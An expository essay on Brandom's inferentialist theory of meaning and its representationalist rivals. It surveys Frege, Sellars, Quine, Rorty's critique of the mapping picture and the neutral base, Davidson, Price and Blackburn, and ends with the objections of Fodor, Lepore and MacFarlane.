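# Inference or representation: Brandom's inferentialism, its critics, and what it takes to have a concept

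## What does it mean to explain meaning by representation or by inference?

Inferentialism is the view in the philosophy of language that words and sentences have their meaning because of their role in correct inference. Inferentialists start from this role and explain reference and truth afterwards. The inferential role of a sentence consists of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. The role of a word is its contribution to the roles of sentences. Representationalists start instead from the relation between words and the things they stand for, and explain the rest of meaning from there. Robert Brandom set out the most developed inferentialist theory at length in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and gives a shorter version in *Articulating Reasons*. He says that he is in the minority and that representation has been the central concept in this area since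 Descartes.

Both sides can accept that words represent things, for example that "Felix" stands for Felix. They disagree about whether that fact explains why inferences with the word are good, or whether the good inferences explain how the word represents. Brandom, in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, holds that anything with the sort of content a sentence expresses also has representational content, which he aims to explain in other terms. David Chalmers (2021) misses this in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, where he defends an inferentialism of his own but describes Brandom as rejecting representational content altogether.

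### What is said, and what it is about

"Felix is asleep" and "Felix is hungry" are about the same cat but say different things about it. According to Brandom, understanding other people requires grasping both what they are talking about and what they are saying about it.

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew a related distinction for single names. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this could believe that the morning star is a body illuminated by the Sun and deny it of the evening star. In an 1892 essay, included in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1952), he concluded that a name has both a reference, the object it stands for, and a sense, which contains the way the name presents that object. He compared the reference to the Moon and the sense to the image of the Moon inside a telescope, which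 is one-sided and depends on where the telescope stands but can be seen by several people. He compared private mental pictures, which he excluded from the sense, to the image on each observer's own retina.

A whole sentence also has a sense, the thought it expresses. Frege took the reference of a sentence to be its truth value, true or false. A more useful notion for what follows is the truth condition, which is how things have to be for the sentence to be true. "Felix is asleep" has the same truth condition whether or not Felix is asleep. Strictly, truth conditions belong to a sentence as someone uses it on a particular occasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example "I am tired now", which has the same meaning whoever says it, although what people say with it depends on the speaker and the time.

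The phrase "theory of meaning" can refer to a semantic theory, which specifies what the expressions of a language mean, or to a metasemantic theory, which explains what it is about the speakers that gives their words those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares this to an anthropologist studying table manners, who can describe which acts count as rude in a certain community or ask how any community comes to have one code of manners and not another. David Lewis, who drew the distinction for language in 1970, wrote that "only confusion" comes of mixing the two topics, and much of the argument over inferentialism shows this confusion. Some inferentialists make the semantic claim that meanings are inferential roles, while Chalmers makes the metasemantic claim that inferential roles give our thoughts their truth conditions.

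### From reference to inference

The representational order of explanation begins by pairing words with things. In a world with only three animals, Felix the cat, Rex the dog and Polly the parrot, each name is paired with the animal that bears it. The word "cat" is paired with the set of cats, {Felix}, and "mammal" with {Felix, Rex}. A sentence of the form "a is an F" is then true if and only if the animal paired with the name belongs to the set paired with the general term. "Felix is a cat" is true because Felix belongs to {Felix}, and "Polly is a mammal" is false because Polly does not belong to {Felix, Rex}.

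The last step is to explain what makes an inference good. "Felix is a cat, so Felix is a mammal" is good because everything in the set of cats, {Felix}, is also in the set of mammals, {Felix, Rex}. Whichever animal "Felix" had named, the premise could not have been true and the conclusion false. The reverse inference, from "mammal" to "cat", is bad because Rex is a mammal but not a cat.

As it stands, this test accepts too many inferences. Suppose Felix alone wears a collar. The set for "wears a collar" is then {Felix}, which lies inside the set of cats, so "Rex wears a collar, so Rex is a cat" passes the same test as the inference about mammals. The usual remedy is to consider other possible situations. If Rex wore the collar, the inference about collars would fail, but there is no possible situation in which a cat is not a mammal. The theorist therefore takes a sentence's truth condition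 to be the set of all possible situations in which it is true, and an inference is good when the premise's set lies inside the conclusion's. Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* describes the representational order of explanation as running from reference to truth conditions to inclusion between sets.

Considering possible animals as well as actual ones also helps with a case from W. V. Quine. Suppose that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. The predicates "has a heart" and "has a kidney" then have the same set, and "Every animal with a heart has a heart" and "Every animal with a heart has a kidney" are both true, but only the first sentence is trivial. Predicates with the same actual reference can therefore differ in meaning, which is why representationalists since Frege have added something to actual reference in their accounts of meaning.

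This approach is attractive because it explains how people understand new sentences from the words and their arrangement. It also lets the theorist assign meanings one word at a time. Brandom compares this to reading a map, where one can learn that a certain dot stands for Cleveland without knowing what the blue wavy lines stand for. Inferentialists most want to overturn this mapping picture, the idea that language is meaningful because its parts stand for parts of the world, as marks on a map do.

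### From inference to reference

An inferentialist begins where that derivation ended. People treat some moves as correct and others as mistakes. From "Felix is a Siamese cat" one may conclude "Felix is a cat", and from that "Felix is a mammal"; anyone who has called Felix a cat may not go on to call Felix a parrot. The content of "Felix is a cat" consists in its place in this pattern. Logicians would ordinarily say that the step from "cat" to "mammal" depends on a suppressed premise, "All cats are mammals". Brandom takes the step as good already, because of what "cat" and "mammal" mean, and calls it a material inference. (What makes such a step correct, on his view, is the way speakers keep score of one another's commitments.)

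Both sides accept the principle, which Brandom credits to Frege, that a good inference never leads from a true claim to an untrue one. A representationalist assumes we already understand truth and uses the principle to define good inference, whereas Brandom starts from the difference between good and bad inferences and takes truth to be what the good ones preserve.

Taken alone, that is thin. If every sentence counted as true, every inference would preserve truth, the bad ones included. So the inferentialist has to use the bad inferences and the incompatibilities as well, to stop "true" from applying to everything. Reference is harder still, as a small experiment with the three animals brings out. Leave the sentences alone and shuffle what the words stand for:

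| Expression | Usual assignment | Shuffled assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Felix |
| "cat" | {Felix} | {Rex} |
| "mammal" | {Felix, Rex} | {Rex, Polly} |

With the shuffled assignment, "Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now names the dog and "cat" now applies only to the dog. "Polly is a mammal" is still false. All six sentences that these words can form keep their truth values, and the set for "cat" still lies inside the set for "mammal", so the inferences are as good as before. Nothing in the inferences between these sentences determines that "Felix" names the cat. Chalmers raises the general difficulty that one can permute what many representations stand for and leave their inferential roles intact. He points out that inference leads from one state of mind to another, while a truth condition relates a mind to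 the world.

An inferentialist therefore needs an account of reference that draws on something besides moves from sentence to sentence. Perception and action are candidates. Brandom looks mainly to the difference between what a claim commits its speaker to and how someone with different beliefs interprets it. The shuffle is also a problem for representationalists. The middle column of the table is a piece of semantics, but writing it down does not explain why that column, rather than the one beside it, is right for speakers of English. Representationalists have metasemantic proposals to explain this, and the best known appeal to causal links between cats and uses of "cat".

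### A disputed ancestry

Brandom claims that the inferential order of explanation has a long history. On his telling, Descartes divided the world into things that by their nature represent and things that can only be represented, and based his explanations on the fact that thoughts have objects without explaining that fact. Spinoza and Leibniz asked what it is for a person to take something as a representation, and answered that an idea points beyond itself because of its inferential relations to other ideas. The British empiricists, like Descartes, took representation as their starting point. Hume took it for granted that his ideas had content and then worried about how they could support an inductive inference. This history is highly simplified, and when he presents it Brandom declines to argue for its boldest claim, that the division goes deeper than the familiar one between empiricists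 and rationalists.

In the *Begriffsschrift* (1879), his first logical work, Frege held that two judgements share what he called conceptual content if whatever follows from the first, combined with other judgements, also follows from the second combined with the same ones. His example is "the Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and its passive counterpart, "the Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". If we add to either the judgement that whoever lost at Plataea went home, it follows that the Persians went home. The two yield the same conclusions whatever premises are added, so they differ only in emphasis, which Frege's logical notation ignores. His criterion does not mention reference. Brandom regrets that Frege later made truth the centre of logic, but adds that this alone did not make him a representationalist, since the later Frege treated truth as indefinable and did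 not build it up from reference.

Brandom continues this history with Rudolf Carnap, who in 1934 defined the content of a sentence as the class of its non-valid consequences. He left out the valid ones because they follow from any sentence and so tell us nothing about a particular one. Wilfrid Sellars replied to Carnap in "Inference and Meaning" (1953), arguing that material rules of inference are as essential to meaning as formal ones. Historians of the subject disagree about who founded it. Chalmers names Carnap, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sellars with the first systematic version. The encyclopedia also traces the wider family of such theories to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". That idea is looser, since things without linguistic meaning, such as hammers, also have uses.

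In *Brandom's Burdens*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore dispute Brandom's claim that Frege and Kant were forerunners of his view. Brandom counts Kant because Kant made the judgement the smallest unit of thought. Fodor and Lepore grant that Frege took sameness of inferential role to be enough for sameness of content, but it does not follow that the role explains the content. Judgements can be the units of inference and still have concepts as their parts. On this reading, Kant and Frege kept the empiricists' account of reference and added an account of predication. Fodor and Lepore also ask which inferences are supposed to fix a concept's content. They think Kant and Frege would have said the analytic ones, those that are good in virtue of meaning. If so, the meaning must be settled before the inferential role can be picked out, which reverses Brandom's order of explanation.

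The first half of this seems right. Two parcels weigh the same if they balance on a scale, but that alone does not settle whether weight explains balancing or balancing explains weight. A test for sameness of content likewise leaves the order of explanation open. The second half is more conjectural. In the passage about Plataea, Frege counts all the inferences one can draw, not only analytic ones. Which inferences that includes depends partly on translation, since the standard English has "valid inference" where Brandom insists that the German means "correct". Frege did write that he started from judgements and their contents, not from concepts, in a passage that Brandom (2025) reproduces for his students in *Handout for Week 2*, but Fodor and Lepore concede that point. Brandom's theory could also be right even if no earlier philosopher held it.

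### Three matters in dispute

The most general disagreement is over whether representation or inference comes first. Brandom argues that picking out Felix accomplishes nothing until one says something about him. For him, naming therefore makes sense only as part of claiming, and a claim is by definition something that can serve as a reason. Fodor and Lepore reply that nobody can judge that Felix is a cat without being able to think of Felix and of cats. In a footnote, Brandom mentions a middle course that he does not take, which is to explore how inference and reference are related without deriving either from the other.

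Whether one explains meaning first by representation or by inference affects one's view of what it takes to have a concept. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red may sort objects as reliably as any person. Brandom, following Sellars, denies that the parrot has the concept, because it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as following from "That's scarlet". For Fodor and Lepore, having the concept of red means being able to think about redness as such, and no list of inferential skills amounts to that. Many philosophers think having a concept requires both some ability to infer and some ability to apply the word to the right things.

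Finally, the two approaches differ in how they explain what two people share when they understand each other or agree. What follows from a claim depends on what else one believes. A Zoroastrian, whose beliefs about the sun are very unlike a modern astronomer's, draws different conclusions from "The sun has risen", and Ernest Rutherford would have drawn different conclusions from a sentence about electrons than a physicist draws today. If meaning is inferential role, these speakers seem to mean different things by the same words. A representationalist can simply answer that they are talking about the same sun and the same electrons. Brandom agrees that they are, but he has to explain what talking about the same thing consists in by describing how people use one another's claims as reasons.

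## Why does Rorty think the mapping picture needs a neutral base?

Richard Rorty (1931–2007), one of Brandom's doctoral supervisors at Princeton, attacked the mapping picture in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) and *Consequences of Pragmatism* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty*, his main target was the idea that knowledge is a mental mirroring of things outside the mind. Rorty thought that since the seventeenth century this idea had given philosophers the job of judging which beliefs, in physics or ethics or religion, mirror those things accurately.

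Rorty argues that we cannot check language as a whole against the world the way a visitor can check a street map by walking down the street. Anyone who looks at the world to check must say, or at least think, what is there, and so must use some language. He wrote that there is "no way to get outside our beliefs and our language" to find a test other than coherence, which is how well a belief fits with our other beliefs.

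Rorty calls statements commensurable if they are "able to be brought under a set of rules" that would show how to reach rational agreement on what would settle each apparent conflict between them. People whose statements are commensurable may go on disagreeing, as long as they know what would decide the matter. He thought theorists of knowledge took all serious statements on a topic to be commensurable because they believed in a "permanent neutral framework", a set of objects or rules common to every way of talking. Such a framework would have to contain a neutral base, meaning descriptions or experiences that presuppose none of the competing ways of talking.

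### Sellars on what the senses give

Empiricists in the first half of the twentieth century had two candidates for the neutral base: what the senses deliver before any interpretation, and what words mean. Rorty called these privileged representations and used Sellars's arguments to reject the sensory ones.

Suppose that having a red sensation already amounts to knowing something. Two people with utterly different theories could then fall back on what they both sense. Sellars called this sort of idea the Myth of the Given, and in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) he pointed out that its defenders tend to hold three things at once:

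- Sensing a red patch is already knowing, without inference, that the patch is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense.
- People do have to learn how to know facts such as "this is red".

The claims that sensing is knowing, that sensing needs no learning, and that all knowledge of facts needs learning cannot all be true. Sellars gave up the first. To know that a patch is red is to classify it, which takes more than responding to it reliably, as a trained parrot can. He still thought that sensations cause people to say "this is red", but he denied that a sensation is by itself a reason for anything.

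An empiricist could instead say that infants are born able to classify colours. That might give human beings some common ground, but they would share this vocabulary because of their biology, and a creature with different eyes might not share it.

### Quine on what words mean

The other candidate depends on a division of labour that Brandom, in *Vocabularies of Pragmatism*, traces to Kant. People freely decide what their words mean, and the world then determines which of their sentences are true. If this were right, two people in a dispute could agree on their definitions, treat truths that depend on meaning alone as rules that neither may break, and settle the rest by observation.

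In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine asked what makes a sentence true by meaning alone. "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic if we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", so we need to know when two expressions have the same meaning. Two expressions can differ in meaning even if swapping them in ordinary factual sentences never turns a true one false, as with Quine's "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Requiring that the swap also preserve truth after the word "necessarily" would rule out this pair, but the philosophers Quine was attacking explained necessity as truth by meaning alone, which is the notion that needed explaining.

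Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in 1956 that many good notions can't be defined in independent terms, and that people who learn the notion of analyticity apply it to new cases in much the same way. That is a fair reply to the complaint about circularity, but it is weaker against Quine's other argument, that we test beliefs against observation in groups and not one at a time. When a prediction fails, we can give up the theory, doubt the instrument or revise some more general principle. We can keep any sentence if we change enough elsewhere, and we can also give up any, including a definition.

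Many people once counted whales as fish. When they stopped, they had either learned something about whales or changed what they meant by "fish", and their use of the words doesn't determine which. Brandom places changes in language on a scale from change of belief to change of meaning, with no sharp line between the two. Rorty therefore used the single word "vocabulary" for what earlier philosophers had divided into a language, with its meanings, and a theory, with its beliefs.

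Neither Sellars nor Quine went as far as Rorty. Sellars kept a distinction between truths that depend on meaning and other truths, and Quine still wrote about a "barrage of sensory stimulation" that theories have to accommodate. Rorty accepted the critical arguments of both but rejected what each had kept.

### The argument in steps

One can reconstruct the argument for the neutral-base worry as follows:

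1. To check whether a vocabulary fits the world, a person needs something to compare it with. To settle which of two rival vocabularies fits better, the rivals need something that both accept.
2. If that something presupposes the vocabulary under test, the test is circular. So it has to be neutral.
3. A bare event, such as light striking an eye, causes beliefs but does not count for or against them. For that, someone has to describe it.
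4. Every description belongs to some vocabulary, and there is no fixed stock of meanings behind all vocabularies to supply common rules.
5. So nobody can make the neutral check.
6. So "it fits the world" explains neither why anyone ought to adopt a vocabulary nor why the vocabulary succeeds.

Rorty accepts that people will go on calling sentences true. In *Consequences of Pragmatism* he says that "truth" is just the name of a property that all true statements share, and that we should not expect an interesting philosophical theory of it.

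Rorty's best example of a clash between vocabularies is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who opposed teaching as fact that the Earth moves. Rorty argues that the two sides also disagreed about what counted as evidence about the heavens, and in particular whether scripture did. The rule that excludes scripture from astronomy became accepted because Galileo's side won, so we cannot use it as a neutral standard to show that Bellarmine was wrong at the time to bring religion into a scientific question.

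In 1611, though, Bellarmine had asked the mathematicians of the Jesuit college in Rome about Galileo's telescope observations, and they confirmed that four bodies move around Jupiter. Their report still depended on some vocabulary, since it required trust in telescopes and some idea of what a heavenly body is. But both sides accepted it, and it counted against the view that everything in the heavens circles the Earth.

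There is a gap in the argument here. A particular dispute calls for something neutral between the two parties, whereas the considerations from Sellars and Quine exclude only something that belongs to no vocabulary at all. So the conclusion holds for a check on language as a whole, and for disputes in which the parties run out of things they both accept. Most disputes are not like that. (Some representationalists, Chalmers among them, do build on a small base vocabulary, which may or may not have to be neutral in Rorty's sense.)

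### Davidson on schemes

Rorty found an ally in Donald Davidson, whose "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) attacks the idea that people with different concepts divide up the same raw material in different ways. Davidson considered two things a scheme might do to this material. If it organises the material, there must already be things in it to arrange, as there are shirts and shoes in a closet, and to say that there are is already to describe the material. If the scheme instead fits the material, Davidson thought that saying a theory fits the whole of experience adds nothing to saying that the theory is true.

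An alternative scheme would then be a theory that is largely true but that we cannot translate into our language. Davidson replied that we understand truth in another language through sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", which depend on translation. So we have no idea what a true but wholly untranslatable theory would be.

In "The World Well Lost", Rorty had made a similar point about the raw material. "The world" that different schemes supposedly carve up has to be something nobody can specify, because as soon as we say that it consists of atoms, or of sensations, we are speaking from within one theory.

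Davidson's argument also makes the lack of a neutral base less alarming. If we can recognise that Bellarmine was talking about the heavens, we must already interpret him as sharing many of our beliefs about them. Two vocabularies so foreign that their users had nothing in common would be untranslatable, and Davidson rejected the idea of an untranslatable scheme. Rorty welcomed this, since he did not think people need to establish common rules before they can talk. Huetter and Ramberg (2023) quote him writing in 1961 that "to keep communication going is to win the game".

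### Maps, menus and bumblebees

Words can represent things even if nobody can check the vocabulary from outside. Suppose a sailor draws an accurate chart of an island, and the island then sinks without trace. Nobody will ever be able to compare the two, but the chart was still accurate. To conclude that representation is an illusion, Rorty would need a further premise, for instance that a relation explains nothing if nobody can verify it from a neutral position.

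It is easy to find useful representations. An electrician with a wiring diagram knows which wall to open. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson remarked that he had been at conferences where the people attacking representation had pieces of paper in their pockets that told them where the dinner was and when the taxis left. Simon Blackburn repeats the joke in *Rorty, Dewey and Semantic Minimalism* and makes the serious case with Captain Cook's charts. The accuracy of the charts explains Cook's fame as a navigator and the success of the sailors who used them. Cook had to go and measure the coastline. He did not arrive at it "by reference to what we already accept", as Rorty says we must when we justify anything.

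Rorty wrote that a pragmatist cannot use the truth of Galileo's views to explain Galileo's success at prediction. Blackburn finds this indefensible, since the fact that there was a bumblebee in the grass helps to explain why someone who looked there came to believe there was one. He suspects that Rorty has misused Sellars's distinction between causes and reasons by treating observation as irrelevant to justification because it is a causal process. On that view, Cook would have been just as justified in publishing his charts if he had hallucinated New Zealand from his bed.

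Blackburn also thinks that Rorty misread one of his heroes, the American pragmatist John Dewey. Dewey had attacked the theory that certain mental items stand for other things by their own power, without anyone using them. That theory is only one account of how menus and timetables work, so it would be strange to reject it and conclude that they do not work.

These replies seem right about explanation. When we explain Cook's success by the shape of the coast, we use our own vocabulary of coasts and rocks, but an explanation does not have to be neutral. A doctor can explain a fever by an infection without first justifying medicine to someone who rejects it. But Rorty's argument does establish a point about justification. If someone rejects our vocabulary altogether, we cannot justify it to them by saying that it fits the world, because they would have to accept the vocabulary before they could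 see that it does.

### Causes and reasons

Brandom finds a different argument in Rorty, one that does not depend on what anyone can check. One claim can justify another, but the rest of the world can only cause us to make claims. Representation is supposed to relate our words to things that are not words, and also to make our words correct or incorrect. If relations between words and things are purely causal, no relation can do both. So we should drop the representational model.

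An obvious objection is that a fact can make a claim true without being anyone's justification for it. Rorty resisted this because he thought facts have the structure of sentences, and sentences are human products. He concluded that there were no truths before there were human beings.

Brandom amends the argument at this point. According to physics, there were photons before there were people, and if there were photons then, it was true then that there were photons. This follows from how the word "true" works. Rorty did not distinguish the act of claiming, which needs a speaker, from what is claimed, which can be true even if no one has ever claimed it. With that distinction, one can say, as most people would, that facts make claims true.

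Brandom also holds that causal relations can sometimes be relations of justification. Someone learning to tell Toltec from Mayan pottery by eye may become reliable before she realises it. She is inclined to call a fragment Toltec but can give no reason. A colleague who knows her record can still reason from "She is inclined to call it Toltec" to "It is probably Toltec", and so credit her with knowledge. The causal link between the pottery and her reports has become a reason because the colleague endorses an inference from one to the other.

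This repairs Rorty's argument but gives up its conclusion, that no relation between words and things can be one of correctness. It does not bring back a neutral base, because the colleague judges the fragments in terms of her own beliefs about them. Rorty doubted that talk of facts was worth rescuing, but he retreated on the main point. Bjørn Ramberg had defended Davidson against him, and in a reply published in 2000, Rorty called it a mistake to have moved from criticism of theories of truth to "a denial that true statements get things right" (quoted in Rydenfelt 2026, *Remnants of Representationalism*). He still held that our interests, not reality, determine what we talk about.

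### Two notions of representation

Huw Price, a philosopher sympathetic to Rorty, grants that some things plainly represent and asks how much this tells us about language. In *Two Readings of Representationalism* he compares the mapping picture to a child's puzzle book, in which each sticker goes on the matching shape in a picture. The stickers are our true statements and the picture is the world as natural science describes it. Statements about right and wrong, or about probability, have no obvious matching shape, so philosophers look for hidden shapes, add shapes to the picture, or deny that these are real statements.

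Price thinks the puzzle arises from treating two notions of representation as one. The first, e-representation, is tracking the environment, as the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the level in the tank. The second, i-representation, is having a role in a system of reasoning, and here he adopts Brandom's account of assertion as a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. If the needle stays at "full" when the tank is empty, it has failed to vary as it should. A driver who says "The tank is full" has also failed by a standard that speakers accept when they make claims. She owes reasons for her claim, and she has to take it back when someone looks in the tank and finds it empty.

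So Price can agree that Cook's charts track coastlines but deny that every meaningful statement gets its content in this way. A statement that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain is related to other statements about probability, and it guides decisions about umbrellas. On his view, these connections give it its content, and we need not look for something in the natural world that it matches.

This is the best reply to the point about maps, and it undermines the assumption that all statements work as charts do. It is less convincing about charts themselves. A sailor who accepts "There is a rock at the harbour mouth" can draw conclusions from it, but the statement is useful to her because people who have looked at the harbour are more likely to make it when there is a rock there. Blackburn stresses that the use of a sentence includes the observation that leads to it and the steering that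 follows from it. Price shows that tracking and inferential role need not go together, but a representationalist can still say that tracking explains much of the inferential role of words such as "rock".

### Changing vocabularies for a reason

James Tartaglia, in an essay also called *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, argues that Rorty's final conclusion undermines his own strategy. If there is no objective truth, because the world can be endlessly redescribed, it is unclear what authority the arguments from Sellars and Quine still have. Rorty usually answered that the traditional vocabulary of philosophy is no longer useful, though it once was, and not that it is false.

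*Conceptual Change and Future Paths for Pragmatism*, a recent paper in the *Southern Journal of Philosophy*, asks by what standard a vocabulary is no longer useful. If the standard is the same for every vocabulary, people have a standpoint outside their vocabularies after all. If each vocabulary has its own standard, that standard cannot give anyone a reason to leave the vocabulary.

When Rorty discusses large changes, he often accepts that they have only causes, not reasons. New vocabularies begin as metaphors that make no sense by the old rules and that later generations learn to use. For all we know, he wrote, Newton's new use of *gravitas* came from cosmic rays scrambling some neurons in his brain, much as a chance mutation led to orchids. He called the results "marvelous". The paper objects that this is praise, and that by Rorty's own account praise has meaning only within a vocabulary.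 Rorty also said that we can reason with people who share enough of our beliefs, but this doesn't help, because the innovators who interest him are those whose words strike their contemporaries as absurd.

The paper argues that Rorty shares an assumption with the philosophers he criticises, that the central thing we do with language is make assertions. An assertion can be true or false only when its words already have a settled use, so a remark that changes the use looks like mere noise. But we also do other things with words. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The motion did not report how people already used the word, but astronomers still gave reasons for and against it. Telescopes had found other bodies of about Pluto's size, and it seemed arbitrary to count one and leave out the rest. Both sides stated their reasons in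 a shared vocabulary of size and orbit. Rorty could say that this small change took place within one vocabulary, but then he would have to say where one vocabulary ends and the next begins.

Henrik Rydenfelt argues that the position Rorty reached after his exchange with Ramberg separates choosing a theory, for which the reasons are empirical, from choosing a vocabulary, for which the reasons are practical. This division closely resembles the one between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and Quine's argument against that distinction works against this one too. Quine compared physical objects with Homer's gods and said that they differ as posits only in degree. He thought we have reason to believe in physical objects because they have proved the better device for organising experience. If Rydenfelt is right, we give up a vocabulary for the same sort of reason that we give up a theory, and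 there is no point at which reasons stop and only causes remain.

Rydenfelt admits that if success in dealing with experience is the test, the physical sciences have a strong claim to preference, which Rorty would not have liked. Rorty and Ramberg wanted to keep the vocabulary in which we treat one another as persons, with rights and responsibilities, from becoming an instrument of prediction and control. Rydenfelt says this fear is a remnant of representationalism, the same fault Rorty had found in Davidson. It rests on the assumption that moral talk loses its distinctive character if it is tested against experience, or that someone must first establish that there are moral facts for it to describe. Dewey assumed neither and proposed testing moral claims by what happens when people act on them.

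This lets Rorty's followers keep the idea of reasoned change without a neutral base, but it is easier to apply to physics than to ethics. Bellarmine and Galileo could both accept a report about the moons of Jupiter, but people who disagree about how to live may also disagree about which consequences count as success.

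## What does Brandom think is wrong with starting from representation?

Brandom agrees with Rorty that a theory of meaning should not begin by pairing words with things, but he does not rely on Rorty's worry about finding a neutral standpoint from which to compare the two. Even with a perfect way of checking words against the world, we would still need to explain what makes the words stand for anything. Brandom accepts that words represent things, but he objects to theories that use representation to explain everything else without explaining representation itself.

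Discussing Price's work in *Global anti-representationalism?*, Brandom (2013) contrasts representational semantics, which specifies what words stand for, with expressivist pragmatics, which describes what people do in using them. He is therefore criticizing a strategy for explaining meaning. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) describes this strategy as a combination of three choices. The theorist explains reference before what sentences say, explains words before whole sentences, and takes words for observable things, such as "red" or "square", as the model for other words. A theorist can make one of these choices without the others.

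In *Motivating inferentialism* (2008, first published in 2005), John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at Pittsburgh, says the representationalism Brandom attacks is so plainly unsatisfactory that it seems to be a straw man. If no one holds the view, its faults do little to recommend inferentialism. So we need to know which theories each of Brandom's arguments affects.

### Representing something to someone

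A crack in a ceiling may have exactly the shape of the Rhine, but it does not represent the Rhine to anyone until someone uses it that way. Suppose a child lying in bed notices the likeness and concludes from a fork in the crack that another river joins the Rhine there. The crack now works as a map for her. Brandom credits Spinoza and Leibniz with the general point, which one can set out as follows:

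1. A mark represents something to a person only if she treats it as representing that thing.
2. To treat it that way is to draw conclusions from it about the thing.
3. So a theory that explains representation has to appeal to inference, and cannot take representation as its starting point.

The first premise is hard to deny for maps, but Fodor and Lepore would deny it for thoughts. As they explain in *Brandom's Burdens*, representational theories of mind hold that mental representations have their own content, and that words and beliefs get their content from these representations. The child does not read her thoughts the way she reads the crack. If she had to treat each thought as standing for something, and did so by having another thought, she would have to treat that thought as standing for something too, and so on without end.

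Brandom can stop this regress by saying that treating a thought as a representation is a practical skill, not a further thought. But then it is less clear that the skill has to be skill in inference. A honeybee also uses another bee's dance as a guide to a patch of flowers. Brandom would say that the bee, like the trained parrot, responds reliably but has no concepts. So the argument depends on his account of concepts, which many representationalists reject.

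It also matters whether anyone still leaves representation unexplained. Descartes may have done so, but MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, points out that Fodor and Fred Dretske, the best-known recent representationalists of this kind, try to explain it by lawlike connections between things in the world and states of mind. Their explanations may fail, but they accept that representation needs explaining. MacFarlane also quotes a passage from *Making It Explicit* in which Brandom says his remarks set conditions for a good account of representation and are not arguments against giving it a central place. Read this way, the argument sets a requirement for every theory of meaning, including inferentialism.

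### Claims before names

On Brandom's view, naming Felix achieves nothing until someone makes a claim about him. We attribute meanings to explain what people do with language, and a sentence is the smallest unit we can use to make a claim. So Brandom explains the content of claims first, and treats a name's content as its contribution to them. He finds the same priority of whole sentences in Kant, Frege and Wittgenstein.

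Fodor and Lepore reply, as they do about Kant and Frege, that judgements can come first in this way and still get their content from their parts. They compare this to the fact that, necessarily, every sister is a sibling, though it does not follow that either concept is made out of the other. They also mention Peter Strawson, who held that referring to something is an act in its own right and comes before asserting in the order of explanation.

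Brandom answers with a comparison from chemistry. Scientists can explain the behaviour of gases by their molecules, and only later explain the molecules by their atoms. The molecules were always made of atoms, but the explanation did not have to begin there. Similarly, a theorist can begin with a small stock of sentences, work out what the words in them contribute, and then use those words to explain new sentences. This shows that his order of explanation is possible, but Fodor and Lepore's is possible too.

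A more serious difficulty is that some representationalists also start with sentences. Brandom mentions Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) as an example. On this approach, the content of "Felix is asleep" is the set of possible situations in which it is true. The theorist then assigns to "Felix" a rule that picks out an object in each situation, choosing the rule so that the sentences get the right sets. Davidson likewise treated reference as a theoretical notion that serves only to help state the truth conditions of sentences. Neither philosopher starts from names or from inference. So the argument counts against a theory that explains names before sentences, but it gives no reason to prefer inference to truth conditions.

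### Explaining correct use

Brandom calls himself a pragmatist about meaning. He thinks we attribute meanings only to explain how people ought to use expressions. MacFarlane compares the concept of meaning to the concept of being chic. It would be absurd to say that a coat passes every public test for being chic but is not really chic, because the concept has no use beyond those tests. A pragmatist thinks the same about meaning, whereas Fodor and Dretske allow that two people might mean different things even if no facts about correct use revealed the difference.

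Brandom adds that inferring is something people do, correctly or incorrectly, so if meaning consists in inferential role, it is already connected with use. Representing does not seem to be an act in the same sense, although people represent things in the course of many acts.

MacFarlane accepts that a pragmatist can be an inferentialist but denies that a pragmatist has to be. Asserting is also something we do, and truth is in some sense the standard for doing it correctly, so truth conditions, like inferential roles, tell us something about the correct use of sentences. The link between truth and correct assertion is not simple, since a person can reasonably assert something false if all the evidence supports it. But the link between good inference and correct reasoning is no simpler, a point MacFarlane takes from Gilbert Harman. Suppose a man believes that it is raining and that if it is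 raining the street is wet, but then sees that the street is dry. He should give up one of his beliefs rather than conclude that the street is wet, even though that inference is valid.

Davidson is a pragmatist who explains meaning by truth conditions. He left truth undefined but explained how a theory of truth for a person's language works together with theories of what she believes and wants. We test these theories together by whether they make sense of her as a rational agent. Fodor and Lepore, who are not pragmatists, also deny that inferentialists have any special claim to the notion of correctness, since truth is what one ought to believe, other things being equal, and representations can misrepresent.

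MacFarlane objects that Brandom's theory has little to do with inferring. The theory describes conversation as a game in which each participant keeps score of what everyone is committed to and entitled to claim. Suppose Tom says that an apple is ripe, someone challenges him, and he replies that it is a red Winesap. If Jill thinks that red Winesaps are ripe, she counts Tom as entitled to his claim, even if Tom himself sees no connection between the two remarks. Her score does not record whether he inferred one from the other. MacFarlane concludes that "inferring has no official place" in the theory, whose rules are for keeping score.

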